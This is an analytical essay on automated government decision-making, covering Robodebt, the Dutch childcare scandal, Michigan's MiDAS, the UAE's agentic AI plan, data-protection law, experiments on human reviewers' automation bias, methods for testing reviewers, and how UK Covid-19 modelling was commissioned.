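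Two recipients challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated the first applicant's debt to nil, hoping to avoid a ruling, but her case led it to consult the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers. He advised that averaged data could not establish a debt without further evidence. In November the government announced that it would stop relying on averages alone.

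The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in 2026 that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading Social Services while the cabinet proposal was in preparation and the other by misleading the ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, including Morrison.

Appeals helped only the people who won them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended a single legal framework for automation in government services, with published business rules that outside experts could examine, and a body that could audit automated decisions. Carney, who wrote one of the tribunal decisions that the department had to explain away, judges in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms since then protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural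 causes.

### When officials are present and the harm still spreads

Adding officials might not have been enough to fix Robodebt, since the Dutch childcare benefits scandal happened even though officials took part at nearly every stage.

From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of error or fraud. One of its inputs was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. An official reviewed the highest-scoring applications but, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), received no information about why they had scored high.

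Much of the damage came from a rule that people applied. The tax administration took the law to require parents to repay a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, such as a missing document or an unpaid part of their own contribution. The country's highest administrative court accepted that reading until October 2019. Officials also stopped the benefits of hundreds of parents at once because the parents used a childminding agency that was under suspicion. In 2017 one of the administration's legal advisers wrote in a memo that the administration had acted wrongly in that case and should compensate the parents, but her superiors set the memo aside.

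Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, in a commentary for Project Syndicate, write that the system wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families and that more than 2,000 children went into state care. It is disputed how many of those children would have gone into care anyway. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the scandal the work of an algorithm, which understates the responsibility of the officials and judges.

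Michigan is a rarer case because error rates are available for decisions made with and without human involvement. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to find fraud. Like Robodebt, it spread earnings evenly, in this case over a quarter, and compared the average with what claimants had reported for each week. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for a finding of fraud. The penalty was four times the sum in question, plus interest.

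When the agency later reviewed its fraud findings, it concluded that 85% of the roughly 40,000 made by the computer alone were wrong. An earlier review of some 22,000 automated findings had put the figure at 93%. Of the roughly 22,600 findings in which a person had played some part, 44% were wrong. Officials did not receive a random selection of cases, so the gap between 85% and 44% does not measure the effect of their involvement. But their involvement was not an adequate safeguard, because nearly half of the fraud findings they had a part in were wrong.

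### The Emirati plan

None of these governments set out to do without human judgment, but the United Arab Emirates has come closer to saying that it will. On 23 April 2026 its cabinet announced a framework to move half of government sectors, services and operations within two years to agentic AI, systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. The Dubai Media Office's official statement, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, describes the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". Over those two years the government will assess ministers and directors general partly on how quickly they adopt these systems.

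Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the plan reckless. They argue that an AI agent's mistake can affect thousands of people before anybody notices, whereas a caseworker's harms one. When agents build on one another's steps, they say, the source of a mistake becomes hard to find. They also object to judging ministries by speed of adoption, which they call "a vendor's metric". This last objection is the most telling, because Robodebt's officials also had a target that they could meet only by leaving people out of the process.

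The AI agents the government has built so far are less ambitious than its announcement. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) reported in May that the first agents work in tax auditing, procurement, customer service and technical support. The customer service agent finds information for human staff, and the procurement agents support purchasing teams. The minister in charge, Mohammad Al Gergawi, says that agentic AI "does not replace people", according to Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*, although his ministry and the Presidential Court have each set a target of 75%. Gokulan reported in *UAE's next AI leap* that the government had signed up 17 AI partners by late November.

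Whether the Emirates reaches its 50% target will depend heavily on what it counts. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of a finance company there, said in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that the target is achievable if it includes services that AI assists, but that trust and accountability still limit fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. Gulf News' *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations* describes a self-assessment to help determine whether a system qualifies as agentic. A ministry under pressure to move fast could use it to relabel ordinary software as agentic, which would do no harm, or could remove a human check to make a system qualify. A published count of the decisions that agents make alone would be more informative than the percentage.

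Albania's AI "minister" is mostly for show. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a virtual assistant from the state's online services portal, as a minister who would make public procurement free of corruption. The decree that followed made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so parliament still has a person to question, at least on paper.

### Where the law draws the line

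Article 22 of the GDPR limits solely automated decisions in the EU, but it makes exceptions when a contract requires the decision, the person has explicitly consented to it, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Governments mostly use the last exception. Because the rule covers only decisions that are solely automated, an agency could try to escape it by having somebody click a button to approve each one.

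In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an organisation to argue that its automated score is not a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores and argued that the banks made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, a refused borrower would be left without protection, because the agency would not have made the decision and the bank would not have calculated the score. By the same reasoning, a fraud score that caseworkers nearly always follow could count as the decision, but the court did not specify how heavily they would have to rely on it.

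The UK has replaced Article 22, which generally barred solely automated significant decisions, with exceptions, with four new articles that generally permit them, subject to conditions, for most data. Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it, and Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. Article 22B restricts such decisions when they use sensitive data, for instance about health or ethnicity. Under Article 22C, other significant decisions may go ahead if the person affected receives information about the decision and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Samiul Huq explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026) that these conditions have applied since 5 February 2026.

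Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act is stricter, allowing an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a specific law permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. A computer may therefore apply a tariff, but an official has to decide whether a foreigner's circumstances amount to exceptional hardship.

These rules leave a gap for AI-assisted decisions. Samiul Huq points out that the Article 22C safeguards stop applying once a person is meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influenced the result. If a system marks someone as ineligible for a benefit and the refusal goes out automatically, the claimant can demand an explanation and a human review. If an official first reads the file for ten minutes and, inclined to trust the system, agrees with it, the claimant keeps the ordinary right of appeal but has none of the Article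 22C rights, and may never learn that a model was involved.

An official's token click would not meet the legal test of meaningful involvement, so an agency cannot lawfully avoid its duties that way. But the claimant has to find out how long the official looked and what the screen showed, and the agency holds that information. Other law addresses part of this problem. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them for human oversight, and Huq argues that an official's common-law duty to inquire extends to the system's reliability. It would be simpler to give people a right to information and an explanation whenever a model materially affected the decision, whoever signed it.

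### Entitlements that a computer can grant

Requiring an official to review every case would also do harm. Many people who qualify for a benefit never claim it because they have not heard of it, cannot manage the form or are ashamed to ask. Since 2015, Austria has paid its family allowance after a birth without an application if the state's registers already hold the necessary information. Having an official check each payment would delay it and add very little judgment.

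In Germany, for example, tax offices may issue an assessment entirely by computer, but a taxpayer can have an official look at the return by writing something in its free-text field. Taxpayers can therefore get human review without first receiving an unfavourable assessment and appealing it.

Automation can be unsafe even when a decision involves little discretion. The Australian benefit formula left officials little discretion about the amount, so a ban on automating discretionary decisions might not have stopped Robodebt. Germany also requires a specific law, which would have stopped it, since the Australian government never obtained one. The system lacked data on how much each person had earned in each fortnight. An agency should therefore ask whether it already holds reliable data for the right period. The answer can change. Australian employers now report pay to the tax office every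 time they pay their staff, which supplies much of the missing data.

The need for human review also depends on whether a decision goes for or against the person. A computer that wrongly refuses or accuses someone with few savings harms them at once, whereas a wrong payment loses the state money and can be investigated later. This is a reason to let a system approve claims but leave refusals to officials, as the UK's Department for Work and Pensions does with benefit advances.

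A weakness of this arrangement is that a wrong approval can lead to a demand for repayment years later. Robodebt began as a search for old overpayments. A government that pays automatically should limit how far back it may recover money it paid by mistake. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended restoring a six-year limit on recovering benefit debts.

### States that no longer depend on people

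*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how automating thousands of administrative tasks could together change the balance of power between a state and its citizens, even though automating a single task, such as paying family allowance, does not.

One argument is that governments serve their people partly because citizens can vote and sue, and partly because governments need them to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. People can strike, and officials and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI systems come to produce most of the taxable wealth and do most administrative and security work, a government will need much less cooperation from its population, which weakens one reason to keep people satisfied. Elections may continue, but citizens will have less leverage to back them up. Cost savings and competition between states are enough to cause this,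 even if nobody plans it and no AI system seeks power.

Oil states are the nearest comparison, since they also need little tax from their citizens, and many are autocratic. Norway is a counterexample. It had a strong parliament and courts before it found oil, and it kept them. This suggests that a government can stay responsive without depending on taxpayers, and that it is wise to build such institutions before that dependence ends.

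Another objection is that democracies already look after people whose work they do not need. Pensioners, for example, produce little but do well because they vote. Citizens will also have AI, and could use it to check a benefit calculation or draft an appeal, which most of Robodebt's targets could not do. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that votes and court rulings take effect only because officials carry them out. This answer is partly convincing, but it shifts the worry from clerical work to the police, the army and the offices that enforce judgments, which are where a government could most reasonably refuse to automate.

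Robodebt only partly supports the argument. Staff such as Colleen Taylor resisted the scheme, and an office run by AI agents would have had no one like her. The people it harmed were also those whose taxes and labour the state needed least at the time, which is roughly what we would expect if the argument were right. But the department ignored Taylor even though it depended completely on its staff, and it was a court case that ended the scheme.

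### Warning signs

Even without access to the code, auditors, journalists and members of parliament can look for signs that administration is drifting towards full automation. No single sign proves it, and several have innocent explanations.

- The number of cases rises far faster than the number of people who judge them. Robodebt went from 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 notices a week.
- The agency makes adverse decisions against people who never replied. It should be able to report what share of its debts or refusals rest on silence, and how many of those people it knows it reached.
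- Officials almost never change the system's output. A very accurate system would produce the same pattern, so the figure needs to be read alongside the minutes spent on each case and the results of an independent recheck.
- Letters give no name or telephone number, or the people who answer the telephone cannot alter the decision.
- The agency keeps losing the same argument on appeal, corrects each case and neither appeals further nor changes the rule.
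- The budget counts the savings before a trial has finished, or managers' targets reward adoption and volume with no matching target for errors.
- Frontline staff report the same fault repeatedly and get standard lines in reply.
- Nobody in the office could decide a week's cases with the system switched off. An agency can find this out by trying it.

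## Testing whether a human reviewer can correct the machine

Few corrections can result from an accurate system or an inattentive reviewer, so an agency that relies on human review has to test its officials as well as its software. Rules that mandate human oversight seldom require such tests.

### What the rules ask of the reviewer

One of the most detailed rules is in the EU AI Act, which requires suppliers to design "high-risk" systems, including many used in benefits, policing and asylum, for human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* says overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence gives reason to doubt it. They must also be able to disregard or reverse any result and stop the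 system safely.

When a system identifies someone at a distance, for instance by their face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law may waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities, although a false match can do great harm in their work.

None of these rules apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the start date at 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as benefits and policing, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

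Under the 2021 wording of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, quoted in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022), a human must make the final decision whenever a federal decision is likely to have a high or very high impact.

Both rules describe the reviewer's position but not the reviewer's results. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively" but sets no measure of effectiveness. An agency could provide a training course, an override key and a stop button without finding out what share of errors its reviewers catch.

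Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts from around the world and found none that required an agency to test how well people work with an algorithm before introducing it. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. Seven call for "meaningful" human input, but none of the seven defines it precisely.

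Green objects that people cannot do what such policies expect of them, and that the policies do harm by making faulty tools look safe and shifting the blame to junior staff. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The companies behind the software and the police chief both blamed the officers, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

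### What reviewers do in experiments

In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) tested whether Dutch civil servants follow an algorithm's advice more readily than a person's, as they should if officials simply obey machines. The 1,345 participants had to choose which teacher's contract a school should not renew. One teacher had the lowest predicted performance score, but another had the poorest written evaluation. Some participants were told that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the others that human experts had.

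When the score came from an algorithm, 4.8% of participants followed it, compared with 8.6% when it came from experts. The great majority in both groups relied on the written evaluation. The survey went out shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which probably explains the extra distrust of the algorithm. Among the 498 participants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, the figures were 6.9% and 8.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Two earlier experiments with Dutch citizens also found no special deference to algorithms.

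In one of those earlier experiments, with 904 citizens, participants were more likely to act on a low score if the teacher was of Moroccan descent, whether the score came from an algorithm or from experts. The civil servants, by contrast, dismissed the low-scoring teacher in 5.0% of cases when he or she was Moroccan-Dutch and in 8.3% otherwise. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the civil servants had learned caution from the scandal. They accept, though, that officials answering a survey through a government-linked panel may have wanted to appear unprejudiced.

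These results are encouraging, but the task was easy in that the evidence against the score was on the page and participants made only one decision, with no other cases waiting. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that deference could grow as officials get used to systems that are usually right.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals resist a system they know may discriminate. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could return or keep borrowed money. They then used the results to train two kinds of model to predict who would perform well, a "generic" kind that took account of gender and nationality and a "fair" kind that did not.

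They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third worked alone, a third with the fair AI and a third with the generic one. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done well. Those with the generic AI read a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI, which discriminated, as the fair one, and they followed neither closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant much more highly, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always taking the AI's advice. Yet professionals advised by the generic AI, which strongly preferred men, discriminated against women, while those working alone slightly favoured women. The fair AI removed the gender gap but left a bias based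 on nationality.

So reviewers can reject much of a system's advice and still adopt its bias. A low rate of agreement is therefore poor evidence that they are correcting anything. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said their role was to represent their employer, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer instructions on when to override. This was an online experiment in which applicants competed for small sums, and the reviewers were not public officials. But a caseworker with a manager and a target is under similar pressure.

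A machine's errors can mislead even experienced reviewers. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, however experienced they were. Explanations can make matters worse. In another experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper, and their choices became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, readable explanation. Language models raise the same concern because they can supply a fluent reason for almost any answer.

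Some real reviewers have done better. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool scores calls about possible child neglect or abuse by the likelihood that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied the tool in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), after a technical fault had made it show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding the tool could require a supervisor's approval. Green cites this finding as an exception to the general pattern.

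The call screeners' case may be an informative exception. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they had reason to doubt a score that did not fit. The Dutch civil servants had the written evaluation. A radiologist has only the same image as the machine, and the Dutch tax officials in the childcare scandal did not even know why an application had scored high. Reviewers seem to correct machines best when they have relevant information that the machine lacks, and an agency can help them get it by letting them telephone the claimant.

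The broadest evidence is less favourable to human review. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks. Working together tended to help when people were more accurate than the AI and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. AI systems have improved a great deal since those experiments, so a reviewer could now make the result worse in more tasks.

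### How a careful reviewer can add errors

A reviewer can add more errors than they remove. Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations to grant or refuse a benefit, and 500 of them are wrong. A reviewer corrects 30% of the wrong ones, which removes 150 errors and leaves 350. The same reviewer mistakenly changes 3% of the 9,500 correct ones, which adds 285. The total number of errors rises from 500 to 635.

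The reviewer is ten times as likely to change a wrong recommendation as a right one, so this is not random meddling. But there are 19 right recommendations for every wrong one, and the small percentage applies to the much larger number. In general, if a share *e* of recommendations is wrong, and the reviewer changes a share *c* of the wrong ones and a share *s* of the right ones, review reduces errors only if

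*c* / *s* > (1 − *e*) / *e*.

With 5% of recommendations wrong, *c* must be more than 19 times *s*, and with 1% wrong, more than 99 times. If the system were worse, with 2,000 of the 10,000 recommendations wrong, the same reviewer would cut the errors to 1,640. So if an agency upgrades its software without changing the review process, review may start adding more errors than it removes.

An agency cannot tell from the number of overrides which kind of reviewer it has. In the table, reviewer A is the one just described, and reviewer B is much better at the job.

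| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 150 of 500 (30%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| Right recommendations spoiled | 285 of 9,500 (3%) | 38 of 9,500 (0.4%) |
| Share of all recommendations overridden | 4.35% | 4.38% |
| Share of overrides that were correct | 34% | 91% |
| Errors remaining | 635 | 138 |

Both reviewers agree with the system more than 95% of the time. According to an external audit that EDPS cites, Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That rate is a good reason to investigate further, but it is consistent with either reviewer.

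Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. Suppose that all 500 of the system's errors were wrongful refusals, and that all 285 of reviewer A's were payments to people who did not qualify. Review would then spare 150 people a wrongful refusal but cause 285 wrong payments. Anyone who thinks a wrongful refusal is at least twice as bad as a wrong payment should keep reviewer A. The agency should publish how it weighs the two kinds of error before it looks at the results, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose the weighting that makes its system look best.

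### A test an agency can run

To measure *c* and *s*, an agency needs cases whose answers it already knows. Airport security software creates such cases by inserting pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, and it immediately tells screeners whether they spotted the weapons. EDPS recommends the technique partly because people who watch a reliable system grow less vigilant, and planted errors give them something to find.

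A benefits office could do the same with old files on which experienced staff have agreed. It would attach a wrong recommendation to some and a right one to others, mix them into the ordinary queue, and withdraw them before any letter went out. The planted mistakes have to resemble the system's real ones, because more obvious mistakes would make reviewers look better than they are.

The test needs more cases than a manager might expect. If reviewers catch 15 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 17% to 43%. If they catch 60 of 200, the range narrows to about 24% to 36%. The test must also measure how often reviewers change a correct recommendation to a wrong one, and measuring a rate as low as 3% takes about 1,000 correct recommendations. Few officials could review that many, so the office would usually have to pool results for a team, which is also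 fairer to the individuals.

Planted errors work only where people agree on the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that an important part of overseers' work, such as judging whether an outcome is fair, may have no settled answer to measure them against. It concludes that for now only expert testimony can prove that automation bias has affected a decision. Where there is no settled answer, an agency can still have two officials decide the same case without seeing each other's answer or the system's. If the two officials often disagree, their disagreement with the machine is weak evidence of who is right. Planted errors also cannot expose a bad rule. An official who faithfully applied Robodebt's income averaging would have passed any test that counted averaging as correct.

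For ordinary work, the office should have someone independent recheck a sample of the overrides and a sample of the cases where the reviewer agreed. Rechecking only the overrides would miss every error the reviewer let through. Setting a target for overrides would be a mistake. According to Green, a decision may count as solely automated under European and UK guidance if the reviewer agrees with the system too routinely. If a manager responded by requiring, say, one override in ten, staff would have to override correct recommendations whenever the system was more than 90% accurate.

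The time spent on each case is easy to record and hard to dismiss as evidence. At five minutes each, 10,000 cases take 833 hours, or about 22 weeks of one person's work. At 20 minutes each, they take more than a year and a half. A budget that covers only the shorter time therefore limits how much reviewers can read. Very short times don't prove neglect in simple cases, but if reviewers spend no longer on difficult files than on easy ones, they are probably not reading either kind closely.

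An office can ask reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the system's, so that they have something to compare with it. Green cites experiments in which this improved joint decisions. Auditors can also use the records to check how often reviewers move their judgment towards the system's and whether they are right to do so. Because this step uses up most of the time the system was meant to save, an office could require it for a random share of cases and for every case in which a mistake would be especially damaging. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions goes further and hides the risk score from its staff altogether.

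Reviewers need the power to act on what they find. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers were formally allowed to change the result, but EDPS reports that they had too many clients and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. An agency can check whether reviewers have this power by asking what happened to the last ten people who overrode the system. It should also hold a drill in which a named official switches the system off for a day, to see whether the office can carry on without it.

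### Loosening review in stages

An agency that has evidence of good performance can loosen its checks in stages. Suppose a health authority lets an AI prescribe for acne, choosing only from a short list of creams. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews the decisions after the AI has made them. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

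The stages are in a sensible order, and the condition is a sensible choice because a poor prescription for it seldom does lasting harm. The number of patients is a weaker basis for relaxing the checks. If a physician who notices every mistake finds none in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be about 3%. A physician who notices only 30% of mistakes, like reviewer A, could find none even if nearly 10% of the prescriptions were bad. Planting a few errors in the first stage would help show how reliably the physician catches mistakes, and so how far a clean record can be trusted.

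A benefits agency could copy the stages but should be slower to move from approval in advance to review afterwards. An acne patient given the wrong cream can stop using it, but a family whose benefit stops may miss the rent before anyone reviews the case. EDPS similarly notes that sampling finds harm only after it has happened and may never find it in cases that aren't picked. It suggests checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. The agency should also be ready to go back a stage when errors rise or the supplier replaces the model.

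### Green's alternative, and the case for the individual reviewer

Green doubts that better training and design will ever be enough. One of his reasons comes from the engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described the irony of installing a machine because it outperforms people and then asking people to check its work. Judging whether a prediction is sound can be harder than making one.

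Governments also want incompatible things from review. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that a score is useless if it is never allowed to change a sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the court should have asked whether the score was good enough.

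Green also argues that an unjust use of an algorithm would remain unjust even if reviewers caught every mistake. Their success might make it harder to object to uses such as facial recognition that expands police surveillance, or to hold an agency's leaders accountable for adopting them.

He therefore proposes "institutional oversight", which moves the main check to the period before an agency adopts a system:

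1. The agency explains in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all. The more a decision calls for discretion, and the less trustworthy the algorithm, the stronger the case for leaving it out.
2. If people are to review the output, the agency shows by experiment that they can. It starts with members of the public, who are cheaper to recruit, and then tests the officials who will do the work.
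3. It publishes the report, and the public or an elected body must approve it before the system goes live. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent to use surveillance technology.
4. The agency keeps monitoring how officials use the system, including whether their overrides treat racial groups differently.

This puts the burden of proof on the agency's leaders, who chose the tool and can withdraw it. Detroit's police chief would have found it hard to blame his officers if he had first had to defend a 96% error rate before the city council.

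Where research has not shown that an algorithm improves human decisions, Green would usually leave those decisions to people alone, without requiring the agency to show that people make them well. The New York bail records suggest that they may not. An agency should give the same test cases to officials working without the system, so that the council can compare the error rates of the officials alone, the system alone and the two together.

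Individual review can also correct mistakes in particular cases, which approval in advance cannot. A council approves a system for thousands of people, and some of them will have circumstances that no test included. Once the mistake had been made, even a well-run approval process would not have helped Catherine Taylor, the Arkansas woman whom a background check wrongly flagged. Reviewers are also often the first to notice that a system is failing in general, as Colleen Taylor did in Australia.

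On paper, the AI Act gives individual review a limited role. Article 14 directs it in particular at risks that remain after suppliers have met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these requirements, which range from risk management and data quality to accuracy and cybersecurity. If regulators enforce them, a supplier cannot excuse a bad system by pointing to the presence of a reviewer, but otherwise Green's second objection will apply to Europe too.

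Green does not want to abolish individual review, so the practical disagreement is about what an agency may claim for it. A reviewer who hears claimants and can change a result is worth having even if total errors stay the same, because some people will have a mistake corrected in time. But the agency should not call that reviewer a safeguard against the system's errors until it has measured how many the reviewer catches. It will have to measure again whenever the supplier updates the model, since the new version will make different mistakes.

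## Commissioning a model for a policy decision

A minister who is considering a lockdown has to frame the question first, unlike an official reviewing a benefit claim, for whom the law has already defined who qualifies. If the minister doesn't, the modellers have to guess at the question before they can run anything, and readers of the results may not notice the guesses.

### What to settle before the model runs

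The person who will answer for the decision has five choices to make:

- The objective. A government that only wants to keep hospitals from overflowing can lift restrictions much earlier than one that wants as few deaths as possible.
- The options. A model can compare only the policies that somebody has put into it.
- The harms. If the estimates cover infections but not lost schooling, closing schools will look better than it is.
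- The time horizon. The costs of a lockdown start at once and the benefits arrive weeks later, so almost any lockdown looks bad over a single month.
- The acceptable risk. Two policies can do equally well on average although one of them goes badly wrong far more often.

Scientists can advise on all five choices, and early results may show that the objective cannot be met, so the minister has to choose again. But the choices also depend on which losses the government is willing to accept, and for whom, and data cannot determine that.

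Officials who commission a model can easily overlook the question of how much risk is acceptable. In August 2020 Treasury officials showed the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, a comparison of ways to manage Covid-19 over the coming months. The early results suggested a "sweet spot" in advising people to take precautions rather than ordering them to, according to the Treasury's statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). Later runs showed that advice carried a much greater risk of a materially worse outcome for health.

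The reason was that advice kept R, the average number of people whom each infected person infects, close to 1. If each round of infection takes five days and immunity changes little, an R of 0.95 cuts new infections to 40% of their starting level over 90 days (18 rounds), while an R of 1.05 multiplies them by 2.4. A minister who wants the best result on average might cite the model in choosing advice, and one who mainly wants to avoid a disaster might cite the same model in choosing orders.

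### Modelling without a brief

In early 2020, UK ministers had made few of these choices, or at least had not told the modellers about them. Requests for advice came mainly from the secretariat of COBR, the ministerial emergency committee, but departments also approached SAGE's sub-groups directly. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the government's questions were often "too granular for the evidence that was available". Requests to model very specific policies overwhelmed SPI-M-O, the committee of epidemic modellers.

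Such requests are hard to satisfy because ten measures that a government can switch on or off separately give 1,024 combinations, even without varying start dates or regions. Other groups, such as the behavioural scientists, sometimes received questions that were instead so vague that they had to clarify them before starting, which delayed the advice.

The requests described measures in detail, but not their purpose. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, testified that the government had not told the modellers what its policies were or what it would count as a successful, or "less worse", outcome. He said "we cannot make a policy-neutral model", according to openDemocracy's *Government's pandemic modellers 'weren't given key policy information'*. A projection of hospital admissions in May depends on what the government does in April, so modellers who don't know what it will do have to assume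 something.

The most serious consequence was a delay in modelling lockdown. John Edmunds, another member of SPI-M-O, told the inquiry that the committee spent too little time modelling lockdown in detail in early March, because it was not clear to him that such radical measures were politically acceptable. Each week of delay meant roughly five times as many infections. The advisers also overestimated the doubling time, which made the epidemic look slower than it was and contributed to the delay. Edmunds was looking back after three years, but if his account is right, scientists narrowed the government's options by guessing what was politically acceptable, and ministers may not have known.

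In her report for the inquiry, Heather Hallett blames this conservatism on a lack of clearly stated objectives and "red lines". Stating red lines would have ended the guessing, but it could also have discouraged modellers from studying options that ministers would later need. If ministers had announced in February that they would never order a lockdown, the modellers would have had a good reason not to study one, and ministers would have needed the results within weeks. A red line should therefore limit only what the minister intends to choose, and every commission should include at least one option beyond it for the modellers to examine.

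The commissioning process improved in stages. In summer 2020 the Government Office for Science and the Cabinet Office's Covid-19 Taskforce set up a system to prioritise and track requests. From December, according to the inquiry, the head of the taskforce attended SAGE and SPI-M-O meetings, which gave the modellers a better idea of which policies were conceivable. Matt Keeling, an epidemiologist on SAGE, dated the first good dialogue between scientists and policymakers to early 2021, according to openDemocracy, about half a year after the request system was set up.

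By then SPI-M-O had gathered that success meant avoiding a major surge over the next six months. This changed its advice, because the modellers could now recommend lifting restrictions slowly and in order, with time between steps to see the effect of each. But Medley's account suggests that they had inferred the objective from conversation and had not received it in writing.

Hallett recommends clear channels for requests, screening to refine them, tracking to prevent duplication, and a better explanation of the government's strategy. She also wants advisers to offer ministers a menu of options, which would help because the people writing the questions in any commissioning system may not know what to ask. About 80% of the advice from Scotland's advisory group answered government requests, but on eight occasions the group advised without being asked, on subjects from testing to communicating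 risk.

### When the estimates cover one kind of harm

SPI-M-O's remit did not include jobs or output, and the government set up no equivalent of SAGE for economics. SAGE's minutes record that the chief economist was overseeing analysis of the economic harm, as a critique on the Economics Observatory website points out. But Clare Lombardelli, then the Treasury's chief economic adviser, later testified that "there was no estimated cost of a lockdown", The Herald reported. There was also no estimate of the cost of not locking down.

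The second omission distorted the advice more. In September 2020, when ministers were discussing a short "circuit breaker" lockdown, the Treasury advised Sunak in a briefing to "push back strongly". The briefing described the lockdown's economic effect as "catastrophic" but did not analyse what would happen to the economy if infections kept rising. Yet the Treasury had already gathered American research which found that people's own caution accounted for between 50% and 90% of the fall in movement, spending and employment in the spring of 2020.

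Suppose output falls by £10 billion during a lockdown. If people's own caution would have caused half of that fall anyway, the lockdown costs £5 billion. If caution would have caused nine-tenths of it, the lockdown costs £1 billion. In these examples, comparing the economy under lockdown with the economy before the virus overstates the cost by a factor of two to ten. This calculation is still too simple, because without a lockdown infections might rise and make people more cautious. In October Boris Johnson, the prime minister, was still asking to see "some SERIOUS economic analysis".

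The August comparison of advice and orders came from a model in which officials had joined a standard epidemic model to NiGEM, an established model of the world economy. Economics Observatory's contributors were therefore not quite right when they wrote that nobody in government was using models that combined the epidemic with the economy. Nor was Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, quite right when he said that the Treasury never modelled the economy in different scenarios while he was there. But the Treasury published none of this modelling, and even Vallance found it "difficult to know exactly what modelling had been done", as The Independent reported.

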